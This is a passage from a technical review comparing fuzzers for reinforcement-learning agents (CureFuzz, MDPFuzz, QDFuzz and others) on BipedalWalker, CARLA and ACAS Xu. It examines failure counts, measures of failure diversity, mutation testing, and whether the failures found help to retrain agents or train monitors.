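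On this reading, CureFuzz ran 0.20 times as many walker tests as random testing because it worked at about 80% of the speed for about a quarter of the time. The curiosity score itself took little time to compute, which agrees with the 0.011 seconds per iteration that He and colleagues measured for all of CureFuzz's calculations.

Retiring seeds would also lower the failure rate. If 10% of one seed's mutations fail and 1% of another's do, a fuzzer that mutates both equally often has a failure rate of 5.5%. A fuzzer that retires each seed after its first failure needs about 10 tests for the first seed and 100 for the second, so it finds two failures in 110 tests, a rate of 1.8%. CureFuzz's failure rate on the walker, 0.63 times that of random testing, is therefore a poor measure of how well curiosity guides input selection.

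If someone sets CureFuzz to run for twelve hours on a fast simulator, it will apparently stop after three. This is a flaw in the tool, but the walker result is only weak evidence against the idea behind it. Changing a line or two of seed management might improve the tool more than a better novelty score would.

### Why the ranking reversed

In their own experiments, He and colleagues found 658 failures on the walker with CureFuzz and 126 with MDPFuzz. In the benchmark, CureFuzz found 1,000 and MDPFuzz found 11,945. CureFuzz's count was about 50% higher than in the original experiments, while MDPFuzz's was about 95 times as high, so the question is why MDPFuzz found so many more failures in the benchmark.

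The definition of failure can't explain the studies' different results for the walker, because both count falls. Hardware is also unlikely to explain a reversal or a 95-fold increase, because each study ran all its methods on one kind of machine and both used Intel Xeon E5 v4 processors.

The code is a much more likely explanation. He and colleagues used the original MDPFuzz release, including its bugs and density calculations. They found 126 failures, close to the 129 that Pang and colleagues reported from 6,695 mutated inputs, so the two campaigns probably ran a similar number of tests. The benchmark's MDPFuzz ran 54 times as many tests as Pang and colleagues did, and each test was 1.7 times as likely to fail, so nearly all of the increase in failures comes from running tests faster. The density model explains only part of the speed difference, since He and colleagues measured its analysis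 at 0.97 seconds per iteration, while each test in the original campaign took more than six seconds. Something else in the older setup was very slow, possibly the simulation.

Slow tests would also hide a limit on seeds. At six seconds per test, twelve hours allow only about 7,000 tests, and a fuzzer with a thousand or so seeds may never run out. He et al. built their corpus by random sampling for two hours, which at that speed gives about 1,100 seeds, more than the 658 failures they found. When tests became fifty times faster, MDPFuzz could use all the extra tests, while CureFuzz reached its seed limit. Both rankings could therefore be correct under their own conditions.

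The weak point in this account is CureFuzz's failure rate. If the walker took five or six seconds per run, CureFuzz completed fewer than 8,000 tests in the original study, and more than 8% of them failed, compared with 1.1% in the benchmark. Retiring the easy seeds would lower the rate over a long campaign, but a sevenfold drop seems like a lot. If the runs were as fast as in the benchmark, the original figures look worse. CureFuzz could have completed about 390,000 tests, so its 658 failures would mean a rate of under 0.2%, about a tenth of the rate for random testing. The missing test counts or a random baseline would have shown which case is closer to the truth.

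The CARLA result is a more serious problem for curiosity because overhead doesn't explain it and there is no sign of a fixed ceiling on the number of failures. The simulator is slow, CureFuzz ran 93% as many tests as random testing, and 100 seeds produced 140 failures. A good novelty score should help under these conditions, and in the original study CureFuzz found about two and a half times as many failures there as MDPFuzz. In the benchmark, however, its failure rate was 6.3%, compared with 6.6% for random testing, so its inputs were no more likely to make the car fail than random ones.

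The two CARLA experiments also differ in other ways. They test different driving agents, and only the benchmark counts failing to arrive in time as a failure, which can happen when the agent waits too long at a junction. The benchmark's agent fails about one random test in fifteen, so a novelty score has less room to help, because many failures can be found without searching for unusual inputs.

Chance could explain much of the rest. CureFuzz's failure count on CARLA had a standard deviation of 42% over five campaigns, so its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 210, or from less than half of random testing's count to a third above it. CureFuzz's average is about two standard errors below MDPFuzz's. Running twenty campaigns instead of five would halve the uncertainty, but would take ten days of simulation for each method.

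## Whether the failures found are really different

On the benchmark's walker, MDPFuzz averaged nearly 12,000 failures per campaign, but a developer can't tell from that count how many distinct faults the robot has. If the robot always trips at the fifth obstacle of a course, before its rangefinder can reach the seventh, the last nine values can take any of 4⁹ combinations without changing the fall. The same fall then accounts for about 260,000 different failing courses.

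A higher failure count does not always mean more varied failures. In Biagiola and Tonella's parking tests, the genetic algorithm found more failures than sampling, but the two sets were about equally varied. Hill climbing's failures covered 66% of the trajectory groups, compared with 41% for sampling, and their entropy was 59%, compared with 23%. Only the difference in entropy was statistically significant. Bartlett and colleagues reported that INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO on the same task but more unique ones.

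### What each measure counts

| Measure | What the tester computes | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied grid cells | Cells of a grid over the state variables that contain a failure | He and colleagues |
| Input clusters | Groups of similar failing test inputs | Kang and colleagues |
| Trajectory clusters | Groups of similar failing runs | Kang and colleagues, Bartlett and colleagues, Xu and colleagues |
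| Entropy | How evenly the failures fall across clusters | Biagiola and Tonella, Bartlett and colleagues |
| Archive cells | Cells of a behavior grid that contain a failure | Mazouni and colleagues |
| Final-state distance | Average distance from each failing run's last state to its three nearest neighbors | Mazouni and colleagues |

If a share pᵢ of the failures belongs to cluster i, and there are K clusters, the entropy is

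−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

A small invented example shows how these measures can give different results. Two fuzzers each find six falls of the walker, and the tester records only the body's final angle in degrees, which is negative for backward falls. Fuzzer A's falls end at −65, 31, 42, 53, 64 and 75. Fuzzer B's end at −63, −62, −61, 51, 52 and 53. The grid has cells 10 degrees wide, and clustering produces two groups, forward and backward.

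| Measure | Fuzzer A | Fuzzer B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied grid cells | 6 | 2 |
| Clusters | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy | 65% | 100% |

Fuzzer A covers more cells, fuzzer B has higher entropy, and they tie on clusters. If all forward falls have the same cause, both fuzzers have found the same two faults, and A's extra cells don't represent additional faults. If a slump to 31 degrees and a dive to 75 degrees have different causes, A has found more faults than B.

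Final-state distance can favor either fuzzer, depending on how many neighbors are counted. The average distance from a failure to its nearest neighbor is 25 degrees for A and 1 degree for B. With the three nearest neighbors, the average is 32 degrees for A and 39 for B. B's average rises so much because its failures form two groups of three, so each failure's third neighbor is in the other group.

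### CureFuzz's distinct failures

He et al. divided each state variable into 5, 10 or 100 bins and counted each occupied cell in the resulting grid as one distinct failure. The table shows averages over five campaigns.

| System | Method | 5 bins | 10 bins | 100 bins | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | MDPFuzz | 9.0 | 17.8 | 29.8 | 120 |
| | CureFuzz | 10.0 | 30.2 | 89.4 | 295 |
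| CARLA, imitation learning | MDPFuzz | 9.0 | 14.4 | 21.6 | 86 |
| | CureFuzz | 10.0 | 27.5 | 60.0 | 181 |
| ACAS Xu | MDPFuzz | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 183 |
| | CureFuzz | 12.0 | 13.6 | 17.0 | 268 |
| Cooperative Navigation | MDPFuzz | 52.0 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| | CureFuzz | 83.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 85 |

CureFuzz finds more distinct failures than MDPFuzz at every grid size, but the size of its lead depends on the number of bins. On the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning, the lead grows from 11% with 5 bins to 70% with 10 and 200% with 100. A finer grid separates failures that a coarser one groups together, until every failure has its own cell and the distinct count equals the total. Cooperative Navigation is nearly at that point with 5 bins.

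On ACAS Xu, CureFuzz's 268 failures fell into 17 cells, about 16 per cell, even with 100 bins per variable. Most of them must therefore be close neighbors. CureFuzz still reached nearly twice as many cells as MDPFuzz.

On BipedalWalker, the counts of distinct failures are 126 for MDPFuzz, 281 for G-Model and 658 for CureFuzz, the same as the total counts. The walker's courses have no continuous values to put into bins, so each different course counts as its own type of failure. CureFuzz therefore found more failures, but the distinct count adds no evidence that they were more varied.

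A larger set of failures will usually occupy more cells even if the search was no better at finding variety. A fairer comparison would count the cells occupied by 120 of CureFuzz's 295 CARLA failures, drawn at random, so that both methods had the same number of failures. He et al. did not report this comparison. The total number of failure types also matters, though. A tester who finds 30 types rather than 18 in twelve hours is better off, even if the larger set also contains more duplicates.

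### Behaviors and final states in Lunar Lander

Mazouni and colleagues scored all their methods on the same 50-by-50 grid of behavior cells. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found up to 189% more failing behaviors than random testing, and Novelty Search up to 138% more. On the walker and Taxi, no method differed significantly from random testing on this measure. Novelty Search found 56% more failures on the walker, but with no clear gain in variety. Results were much the same with the other three pairs of descriptors. The evidence that quality-diversity search finds more varied faults therefore comes mainly from Lunar Lander.

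The team also compared final states, to get a measure that did not depend on the chosen descriptors. The Lunar Lander result reversed on this measure, with the quality-diversity methods' failing runs ending in states up to 30% less spread out than those of random testing. On Taxi, MDPFuzz found fewer failures than random testing, but their final states were up to 50% more spread out.

Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft first touched down in many different ways and then hit the same edge of the terrain. The behavior grid records the first touchdown, so it shows variety even though the final states are clustered. Whether these are different faults is debatable. A developer working on the approach would want to see all the bad touchdowns, but one working on the craft's movement along the ground might see only one problem.

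Crowding could also explain part of the reversal. MAP-Elites found up to three times as many failures as random testing, and packing more points into the same space brings them closer together. If the points are evenly spaced, tripling their number cuts the distance between neighbors by about 42% in two dimensions and 31% in three. A drop of up to 30% could therefore occur even if MAP-Elites' failures covered as large a region as those from random testing.

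The cell count has the opposite bias, since more failures tend to fill more cells. But cells usually get harder to fill as the easy ones run out, and the number of failing behaviors MAP-Elites found still rose by 189%, almost as much as its number of failures, which rose by 206%. So its extra failures were probably not just repeats of the same few touchdowns.

### Clusters in the 2026 benchmark

Kang and colleagues clustered the failing inputs and the failing trajectories from their twelve-hour campaigns. The table shows the average number of clusters over five campaigns.

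| Method | Walker, inputs | Walker, trajectories | CARLA, inputs | CARLA, trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On Mountain Car, every method scored 2.0 on trajectories and between 2.0 and 2.8 on inputs.

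On CARLA, CureFuzz had the most input clusters and G-Model had the most trajectory clusters. MDPFuzz found the most failures there but scored only 2.0 on trajectory clusters, which Kang and colleagues take to mean that its failures were very similar. On the walker, CureFuzz scored 2.0 on both measures, the lowest value in the table.

The paper's text gives SeqDivFuzz the highest trajectory diversity on the walker, at 8.0, but the table lists 8.0 as its input diversity and 2.0 as its trajectory diversity. The abstract's claim that SeqDivFuzz excels at finding diverse failing behaviors therefore has little support. In the paper's statistical ranking, which pools the three tasks, random testing, G-Model and QDFuzz share the top group for trajectory diversity, while SeqDivFuzz, CureFuzz and MDPFuzz are in the lower group. The methods do not differ significantly in input diversity.

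These scores are hard to interpret because of how Kang and colleagues choose the number of clusters. Following a rule from Bartlett and colleagues, they accept more clusters only if the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each item is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, improves by at least 20%. The silhouette score requires at least two clusters, so 2 may be the lowest possible result. Twenty of the benchmark's 36 averages are exactly 2.0, with no variation between campaigns. MDPFuzz's 2.0 on CARLA could therefore mean one kind of failure, two kinds, or many kinds with no clear gaps between them.

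The 20% rule can also turn a small difference in silhouette score into a large difference in the number of clusters. If two clusters score 0.30, sixteen clusters need at least 0.36, so a set of failures that scores 0.35 with sixteen clusters counts as 2, while one that scores 0.37 counts as 16. The walker's trajectory scores seem to fit this pattern, since each method gets either 2.0 or at least 13. The number of failures may also have influenced the result, because the three methods with the low score found about 1,000 failures or fewer and the others found more than 7,000.

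Counting input clusters may even give higher scores to narrower searches. Random testing samples the whole input space, yet it scores 2.0 on inputs in all three tasks. Evenly scattered inputs don't form distinct groups, so nothing leads the rule to choose more than two clusters. A fuzzer that mutates a limited set of seeds can produce tight families of inputs around them, which clustering separates easily. On CARLA, the four methods that mutate seeds score between 4.0 and 12.0, while random testing and G-Model, which generate each input afresh, both score 2.0. CureFuzz's 12.0 may therefore reflect a dozen or so separate families of mutated inputs rather than a wider search than random testing's.

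Trajectory clusters are closer to what a developer cares about, but they depend on which measurements the tester records. Bartlett and colleagues follow the Humanoid robot's vertical movement, so a forward and a backward fall can look identical. Like Xu and colleagues, they also pad short runs with zeros so that all runs have the same length. Suppose two robots stand at a height of 1 meter and fall in the same way, one at step 100 and the other at step 200. Padding makes their records differ by 1 in each of 100 steps, so the distance between them is 10. Clustering could then separate the falls by when they happened instead of how.

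Xu and colleagues use the same clusters for every method and repeat the comparison for every number of clusters from 2 to 40. On the self-driving car, when each method ranked a random pool of configurations, several rival surrogates covered more clusters than DreamTest when there were few clusters, but DreamTest led when there were more. A comparison at only one number of clusters could therefore have favored either side. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that cluster coverage is only a stand-in for distinct faults, even when a result holds across the whole range.

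### Overlap between methods

Kang and colleagues also compared the starting states of the failures and found almost no overlap between methods on any task. They conclude that the methods explore different regions and complement one another, and recommend combining them.

Low overlap is weak evidence for combining methods, though combining them may well be sensible. At a failure rate of 1.6%, about 17 million of the walker's billion or so possible courses make it fall. If two independent random campaigns each found 8,000 of these, they would share about four, despite using the same method. In Mountain Car, where the starting position is continuous, two campaigns would hardly ever find exactly the same failure.

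The baseline for this comparison should be the overlap between two campaigns of the same fuzzer. Comparing clusters instead of individual inputs would also help. If MDPFuzz's failures covered clusters 1 to 5 and QDFuzz's covered clusters 4 to 9, running both would be worthwhile. If both covered clusters 1 to 5, the second fuzzer would add little, even if its inputs were very different.

### Judging a method by its own measure

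MAP-Elites tries to fill a grid of behaviors, and Mazouni and colleagues scored every method by how much of that grid it filled, which gives MAP-Elites an obvious advantage. The result still shows that the search works as intended, but it can't show that the grid's cells correspond to faults. Comparing final states was a good safeguard because none of the methods searched directly for spread-out final states. In that comparison, the advantage of MAP-Elites on Lunar Lander disappeared.

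The same problem affects the grid counts of He and colleagues, though less severely. CureFuzz rewards unfamiliar states, and the grid counts failures in different parts of the state space. MDPFuzz also rewards unfamiliar states, so the grid doesn't obviously favor CureFuzz over it. G-Model looks for new final states, so it is at a disadvantage if the grid cells describe where runs begin.

INDAGO-Nexus optimizes for varied inputs, and on Parking its input entropy was 64%, against 0% for INDAGO. Its trajectory entropy, which it doesn't optimize, was also higher, but by much less (62% against 49%). On the self-driving car, however, its trajectory entropy was twice INDAGO's while its input entropy was slightly lower, so optimizing a measure doesn't guarantee a better score on it.

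### Planting known faults

A tester could avoid many of these problems by deliberately putting faults into agents and checking which fuzzers reveal them. This is called mutation testing. It changes the agent, whereas a fuzzer's mutations change the test input. In ordinary software, the tester makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small defect, and counts how many the tests detect, or "kill".

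Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in *µPRL*. They sorted mistakes that developers had reported on Stack Exchange and GitHub into 48 types, and from these derived fifteen ways to create a faulty agent. Their tool, µPRL, implements eight of them. For example, it can train an agent for too few episodes or change how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

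Training involves chance, so a single faulty agent could do worse than a normal one through bad luck. Thomas and colleagues therefore trained ten normal agents and ten faulty ones (mutants) for each setting, in pairs with the same random seeds. They ran the tests on both members of each pair and counted a mutant as killed if it failed significantly more often under Fisher's exact test. If the normal agent fails 5 of 100 tests, the tests kill a mutant that fails 15 but not one that fails 12, because the smaller difference could be chance. The mutation score is the average share of pairs in which the tests kill the mutant, leaving out pairs in which the mutant did better than the normal agent.

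They also discarded mutants that would make the score uninformative. They treated a mutant as probably equivalent to the normal agent if even the situations used in training could not distinguish the two. They considered a mutant too easy to detect if it failed more than 90% of the training situations that the normal agent passed.

To check whether the score separates good tests from bad ones, they built a weak and a strong test generator. The weak one kept the 50 of 200 random situations that the normal agent handled most comfortably. The strong one used a neural network to pick situations in which the mutant was likely to fail. On Lunar Lander, with agents trained by the same algorithm as the benchmark's CARLA driver, the weak tests scored 0.08 and the strong ones 0.73. On Cart Pole, the weak and strong scores were much closer, at 0.66 and 0.71 for one training algorithm and 0.45 and 0.55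 for the other. The method therefore seems more useful on harder tasks.

Thomas and colleagues did not test the fuzzers this way, but their definition allows test generators that adapt to each agent, as fuzzers do. Researchers could run CureFuzz, MDPFuzz and random testing on the same 40 mutants with the same budget. If CureFuzz killed 30 mutants and random testing killed 20, CureFuzz would have revealed more of the 40 faults, and researchers would not have to choose bins, clusters or descriptors to make the comparison.

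Such a score would still not measure variety within a single agent. A fuzzer can kill a mutant by finding the same fall many times, because the test compares only how often the two agents fail. An agent trained for too few episodes may also fail in a dozen ways that all have one known cause. To count several faults in one agent, the tester would have to plant several, for example by training a walker to stumble at three particular arrangements of obstacles and counting how many each fuzzer finds. The planted stumbles might be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the experiment would need many kinds.

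The compute required is another obstacle. Thomas and colleagues trained about 1,700 mutant agents for their four relatively small environments, and training that many drivers for CARLA would take far more compute. The walker would be a more practical place to start, since its simulator is fast and most of the fuzzers already support it.

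## Whether varied failures help to repair and monitor agents

Clusters and cells matter to a developer only if varied failures are more useful than many similar ones. He et al. argue that variety gives developers more situations in which to debug and repair an agent. Mazouni et al. add that it shows the range of wrong decisions an agent can make. The claim is plausible, since a walker retrained on a thousand forward falls at the same kind of stump might learn to cross that stump but still tip backwards on steps.

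Some related research supports the idea that varied failures help to repair agents. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trained agents against adversaries, which are networks that learn to make the agent do badly. An agent trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs, while agents trained against three generally still performed well. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a language model improves more on problems where its wrong answers vary than on problems where it keeps making the same mistake. This is only a correlation, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer may simply be harder to correct.

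### Repairing the ACAS Xu networks

The earliest repair experiments used the collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu, where a person can work out which turn would have avoided a collision. Pang and colleagues labeled the frames of MDPFuzz's failing runs with the right maneuvers. They fine-tuned the networks on 13,600 of these frames and an equal number from random runs. MDPFuzz then found 29 failures in twelve hours, compared with 139 before the repair.

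He and colleagues followed the same procedure with the failures from one CureFuzz campaign. When they ran CureFuzz again after the repair, it found 55 failures of four distinct types, which they report as a 73% reduction. That percentage implies about 204 failures before the repair, although CureFuzz averaged 268 on ACAS Xu.

Both experiments tested the repaired agent with the same fuzzer that had found the failures used to train it. This is a weak test because a fuzzer tends to search the same regions each time. If the repair removed collisions there but caused new ones elsewhere, the fuzzer would find fewer collisions even though the aircraft was no safer. Pang and colleagues also checked 3,000 random situations that had not led to a collision, and the average reward hardly changed, from 30.73 to 30.74. The repair therefore didn't harm ordinary flying, but a few new collisions could easily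 go unnoticed in an average. The study by He and colleagues reports no test on other inputs or with another fuzzer.

Neither experiment compared varied failures with similar ones, so they show that failures can help with repair but not that variety does.

### Retraining the walker

Kang and colleagues included a more demanding repair test in their 2026 benchmark. They ran it only on BipedalWalker, because they expected an agent to overfit on Mountain Car and estimated that training on CARLA would take more than a month.

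They split each fuzzer's failing runs into transitions, the single steps from one state to the next, and mixed 10,000 transitions per fuzzer with 90,000 from the agent's original training data. During training, a failing transition was ten times as likely to be sampled as a normal one, so failing transitions made up about 53% of the samples. After 50,000 updates at a very low learning rate, they ran the fuzzers for another twelve hours from the same initial seeds.

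Fixing the number of transitions suits a study of variety because a fuzzer couldn't get better results merely by supplying more data. SeqDivFuzz's 85 failures got as much weight in training as MDPFuzz's 8,952.

The table shows what each fuzzer found before and after the walker was retrained on the failures from that fuzzer. It also shows how often each retrained walker fell on the 1,000 random courses that Kang and colleagues had set aside. The original walker fell on 16 of them.

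| Source of training failures | Failures before | Failures after | Change | Falls on 1,000 held-out courses | Falls on courses the original passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | 2,418 | 1,414 | −41.5% | 19 | 15 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | −19.5% | 13 | 9 |
| G-Model | 773 | 664 | −14.1% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | −11.8% | 16 | 14 |
| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | −8.1% | 26 | 20 |
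| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 0% | 17 | 13 |

QDFuzz has by far the largest reduction, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the variety and quality of its failures. But on the held-out courses, the walker trained on those failures fell slightly more often than the original.

The last column is the most revealing because it shows that training introduced new falls. After training on MDPFuzz's failures, the walker fell on 13 courses, including nine where the original had not fallen, but it had learned to cross 12 of the 16 courses where the original had. For the other walkers, training fixed 10 to 14 old falls and introduced 11 to 20 new ones. None of the changes in the total number of falls is large enough to rule out chance.

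Many of these courses are probably borderline for the walker, so almost any small change to the policy would change which ones it fails. Kang and colleagues could have checked this by giving another walker the same number of updates on normal transitions alone. Without that control, we don't know how much of any change came from the failures.

### Testing repaired walkers with other fuzzers

Kang and colleagues also ran every fuzzer on every retrained walker, which avoids the main weakness of the ACAS Xu experiments. Each entry below is the change in the number of failures found, so a negative number means the walker became more robust against that fuzzer.

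| Training failures from | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
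| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

Training on CureFuzz's failures raised the number that random testing found by 47.8%. Kang and colleagues suggest that CureFuzz's failures are so unusual that they pull the policy away from ordinary courses. Training on SeqDivFuzz's failures lowered the count for every fuzzer, by between 2.0% and 79.5%. (The paper's text gives the lower figure as 17.5%, but its table shows 2.0%.)

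In the cross-tests, four of the other five sets of failures reduced QDFuzz's count by more than its own failures did, so its 41.5% reduction is also weak evidence of the quality of the failures it found. CureFuzz's 0% is equally uninformative, because its count hardly depends on which agent it tests. SeqDivFuzz's counts are so small that a 15% change is only 13 failures.

That leaves random testing and MDPFuzz as the most useful methods for evaluating the training sets. Training on failures from random testing, MDPFuzz and SeqDivFuzz lowered the failure counts from both methods, while training on failures from CureFuzz, G-Model and QDFuzz raised them.

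This grouping doesn't match the measured variety of the failures. QDFuzz's walker failures formed the most trajectory clusters but did harm, while SeqDivFuzz's tied for the fewest and helped. SeqDivFuzz had the most input clusters, so variety of courses may matter more than variety of falls. But only one fuzzer supports that idea, since the other five all had the same score for inputs.

Even the clearest effects of retraining may not be real. Random testing found 6,502 failures in the walker retrained on CureFuzz's failures, 47.8% more than the 4,399 it found just before retraining. But that is 19% fewer than the 8,026 it found in the original walker during the benchmark's main campaigns. The unexplained gap between the two counts for the original walker is larger than the apparent increase after retraining.

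The results for the retrained walkers are uncertain because they include neither the number of tests nor the spread between repetitions. Two results for the walker trained on failures found by random testing also conflict. It fell on 26 held-out courses, up from 16, yet random testing found 8.1% fewer failures on it. Both measures use random courses, so they should have both risen or both fallen.

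### Learning what to do instead

A failing run shows the agent what went wrong but not necessarily what it should have done. In the ACAS Xu repairs, people supplied the right action for each frame. The walker had only its own failing steps and their rewards, and it couldn't try alternatives because the updates used stored data. So lack of variety may not have been the main obstacle to repair.

*LEAF* (2026) fine-tuned robot policies on a mixture of successful and failed runs, each labeled with its outcome, and then conditioned the policies on success. This did not improve their ability to recover from mistakes, though the experiment doesn't establish why. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses quality-diversity search to find environments in which a robot sometimes fails, then trains the robot to imitate its own shortest successful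 run in each. Environments in which it always fails can't be used because they provide no successful run to imitate. The method also mixes in 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting.

*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) also uses successful runs to repair agents. The agents play Super Mario Bros. A search finds one way through a level and records the places where it had to backtrack from a fatal move. Safety tests start from those places. A fuzzer then generates many different successful runs. When the agent fails a test, training replays the parts of those runs near the failure.

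They compared repair with further ordinary training, a control that Kang and colleagues lacked. On two levels, extra training didn't make the agent safer, while two rounds of repair removed most of the failures. After only the first round, the level 4 agent was less safe overall, because the repair fixed most of the known failures but caused others elsewhere. The level 3 agent passed nearly all its tests but still died early, at a point that the tests didn't cover.

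Developers can also let the agent practice from situations it handles badly. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) test the policy repeatedly during training and start some of the later training runs from states where it did worse than it should have. Compared with standard training, this gave clearly positive results in two of six environments, including Lunar Lander, mildly positive results in two and mixed results in two. BipedalWalker was one of the mixed cases, perhaps because training there is unstable and the policy forgets ordinary courses while practicing hard ones. The researchers also warn that an agent can overfit when testing finds only a few such states. This is a reason to want a broad set of failures, although they didn't vary the set's breadth separately from its size.

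### Recognizing a fall

Developers can train a monitor to recognize abnormal behavior without changing the policy. Pang and colleagues did this by comparing an agent's neuron activity with clusters of activity from normal and failing runs. For each agent, their detector had at least a 78% chance of ranking a random abnormal example above a random normal one, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kang and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the walker's observations and actions, one for each fuzzer. Each training set had 3,000 samples, 30% of them from failing runs. A failing sample covers the last 25 steps before the fall, and a normal one covers 25 random steps from a successful run. They then tested each classifier on every fuzzer's samples. Accuracy on another fuzzer's samples was above 95% in 21 of the 30 pairings and never below 93%.

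This result is only weak evidence against the claim that the fuzzers find different failures. The starting courses hardly overlapped, yet one classifier recognized nearly all of the falls they led to. A robot about to hit the ground probably looks much the same whether it slipped at a pit or caught its foot on a stump. The classifier can therefore succeed by recognizing a body that is already toppling, which reveals little about the fault that caused the fall.

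The classifiers' accuracy was high, but it varied with the source of the test samples. The classifier trained on random testing's failures was 93.17% accurate on CureFuzz's samples, with a false-alarm rate of 0.24%. If 30% of those samples were falls, it missed about 22% of them. The classifier trained on CureFuzz's failures was 99.67% accurate on random testing's samples. Classifiers trained on MDPFuzz's and QDFuzz's failures also did worst on those of CureFuzz and G-Model. CureFuzz and G-Model therefore seem to find some falls that are rare in the larger collections, which is better evidence of real differences than the lack of shared courses.

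The evidence for SeqDivFuzz is weaker because some of the 900 failing samples were probably repeats. It averaged 97 failures per campaign on the walker, so five campaigns would supply only about half that number.

An earlier window would be a better test of both variety and usefulness. To predict a fall from steps well before the robot lost its balance, a classifier would need to recognize the situations that lead to falls. Predicting the fall that early would also leave time to intervene. *SMARLA* (2023) describes a monitor that predicts safety violations about halfway through a run. If a monitor trained on MDPFuzz's failures could predict QDFuzz's failures that early, the two fuzzers would probably be finding similar faults.

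### Choosing tests for other agents

Tests that an agent failed may no longer challenge it after retraining. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well failures carry over between agents. They trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games and counted a test as failed if the game ended within ten steps. They then tested 20 other strong policies on failures that MDPFuzz had found with the best policy. The average failure rate was 24% in Breakout, 42% in Asterix, 50% in Seaquest and 88% in Space Invaders.

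Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, looks for tests that are solvable, difficult and varied. It runs each candidate on a group of m policies and computes

difficulty = (number of policies that fail) / m, or 0 if all of them fail

With 15 policies, a test that 14 of them fail scores 0.93, but a test that all 15 fail scores 0 because it may be impossible to pass. The method then places the test in a grid, as MAP-Elites does, and keeps only the hardest test in each cell. The grid's two axes, which require no knowledge of the game, measure how much the policies' observations differ from one another and how confident the policies are in their choice of action.

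Using 15 policies to select from MDPFuzz's failures raised the average failure rate on the 20 other policies by about 17 percentage points in Breakout and by between 5 and 11 points in the other games. Each extra policy requires the same amount of computation but adds less difficulty than the one before. The highest possible score rises from 0.50 to 0.67 with the third policy, but by only 0.005 with the fifteenth.

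Betten and colleagues compared the grid with taking the 2,500 hardest tests, and found that the grid made the tests more varied in three of the four games. In Space Invaders, the policies encountered about 31 different observations per test with the grid and 2.3 without it. In Asterix, one policy accounted for 91% of all passes on the hardest tests, so those tests probably repeated a few situations that only this policy could handle. With the grid, passes were spread almost evenly over the policies. In Breakout, the simplest game, the grid slightly reduced the number of different observations.

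Such a suite would be a useful check on a repair, since it would not depend on the fuzzer that supplied the training failures, and each test would be one that at least one policy had passed. But Betten and colleagues did not retrain any agents with it, so their results don't show whether varied tests lead to better repairs. The suite also favors weaknesses that many agents share. A test that only one of the 15 policies fails scores 0.07 and is replaced by any harder test in its cell, even if it reveals the one serious fault in the agent that a developer is about to deploy.
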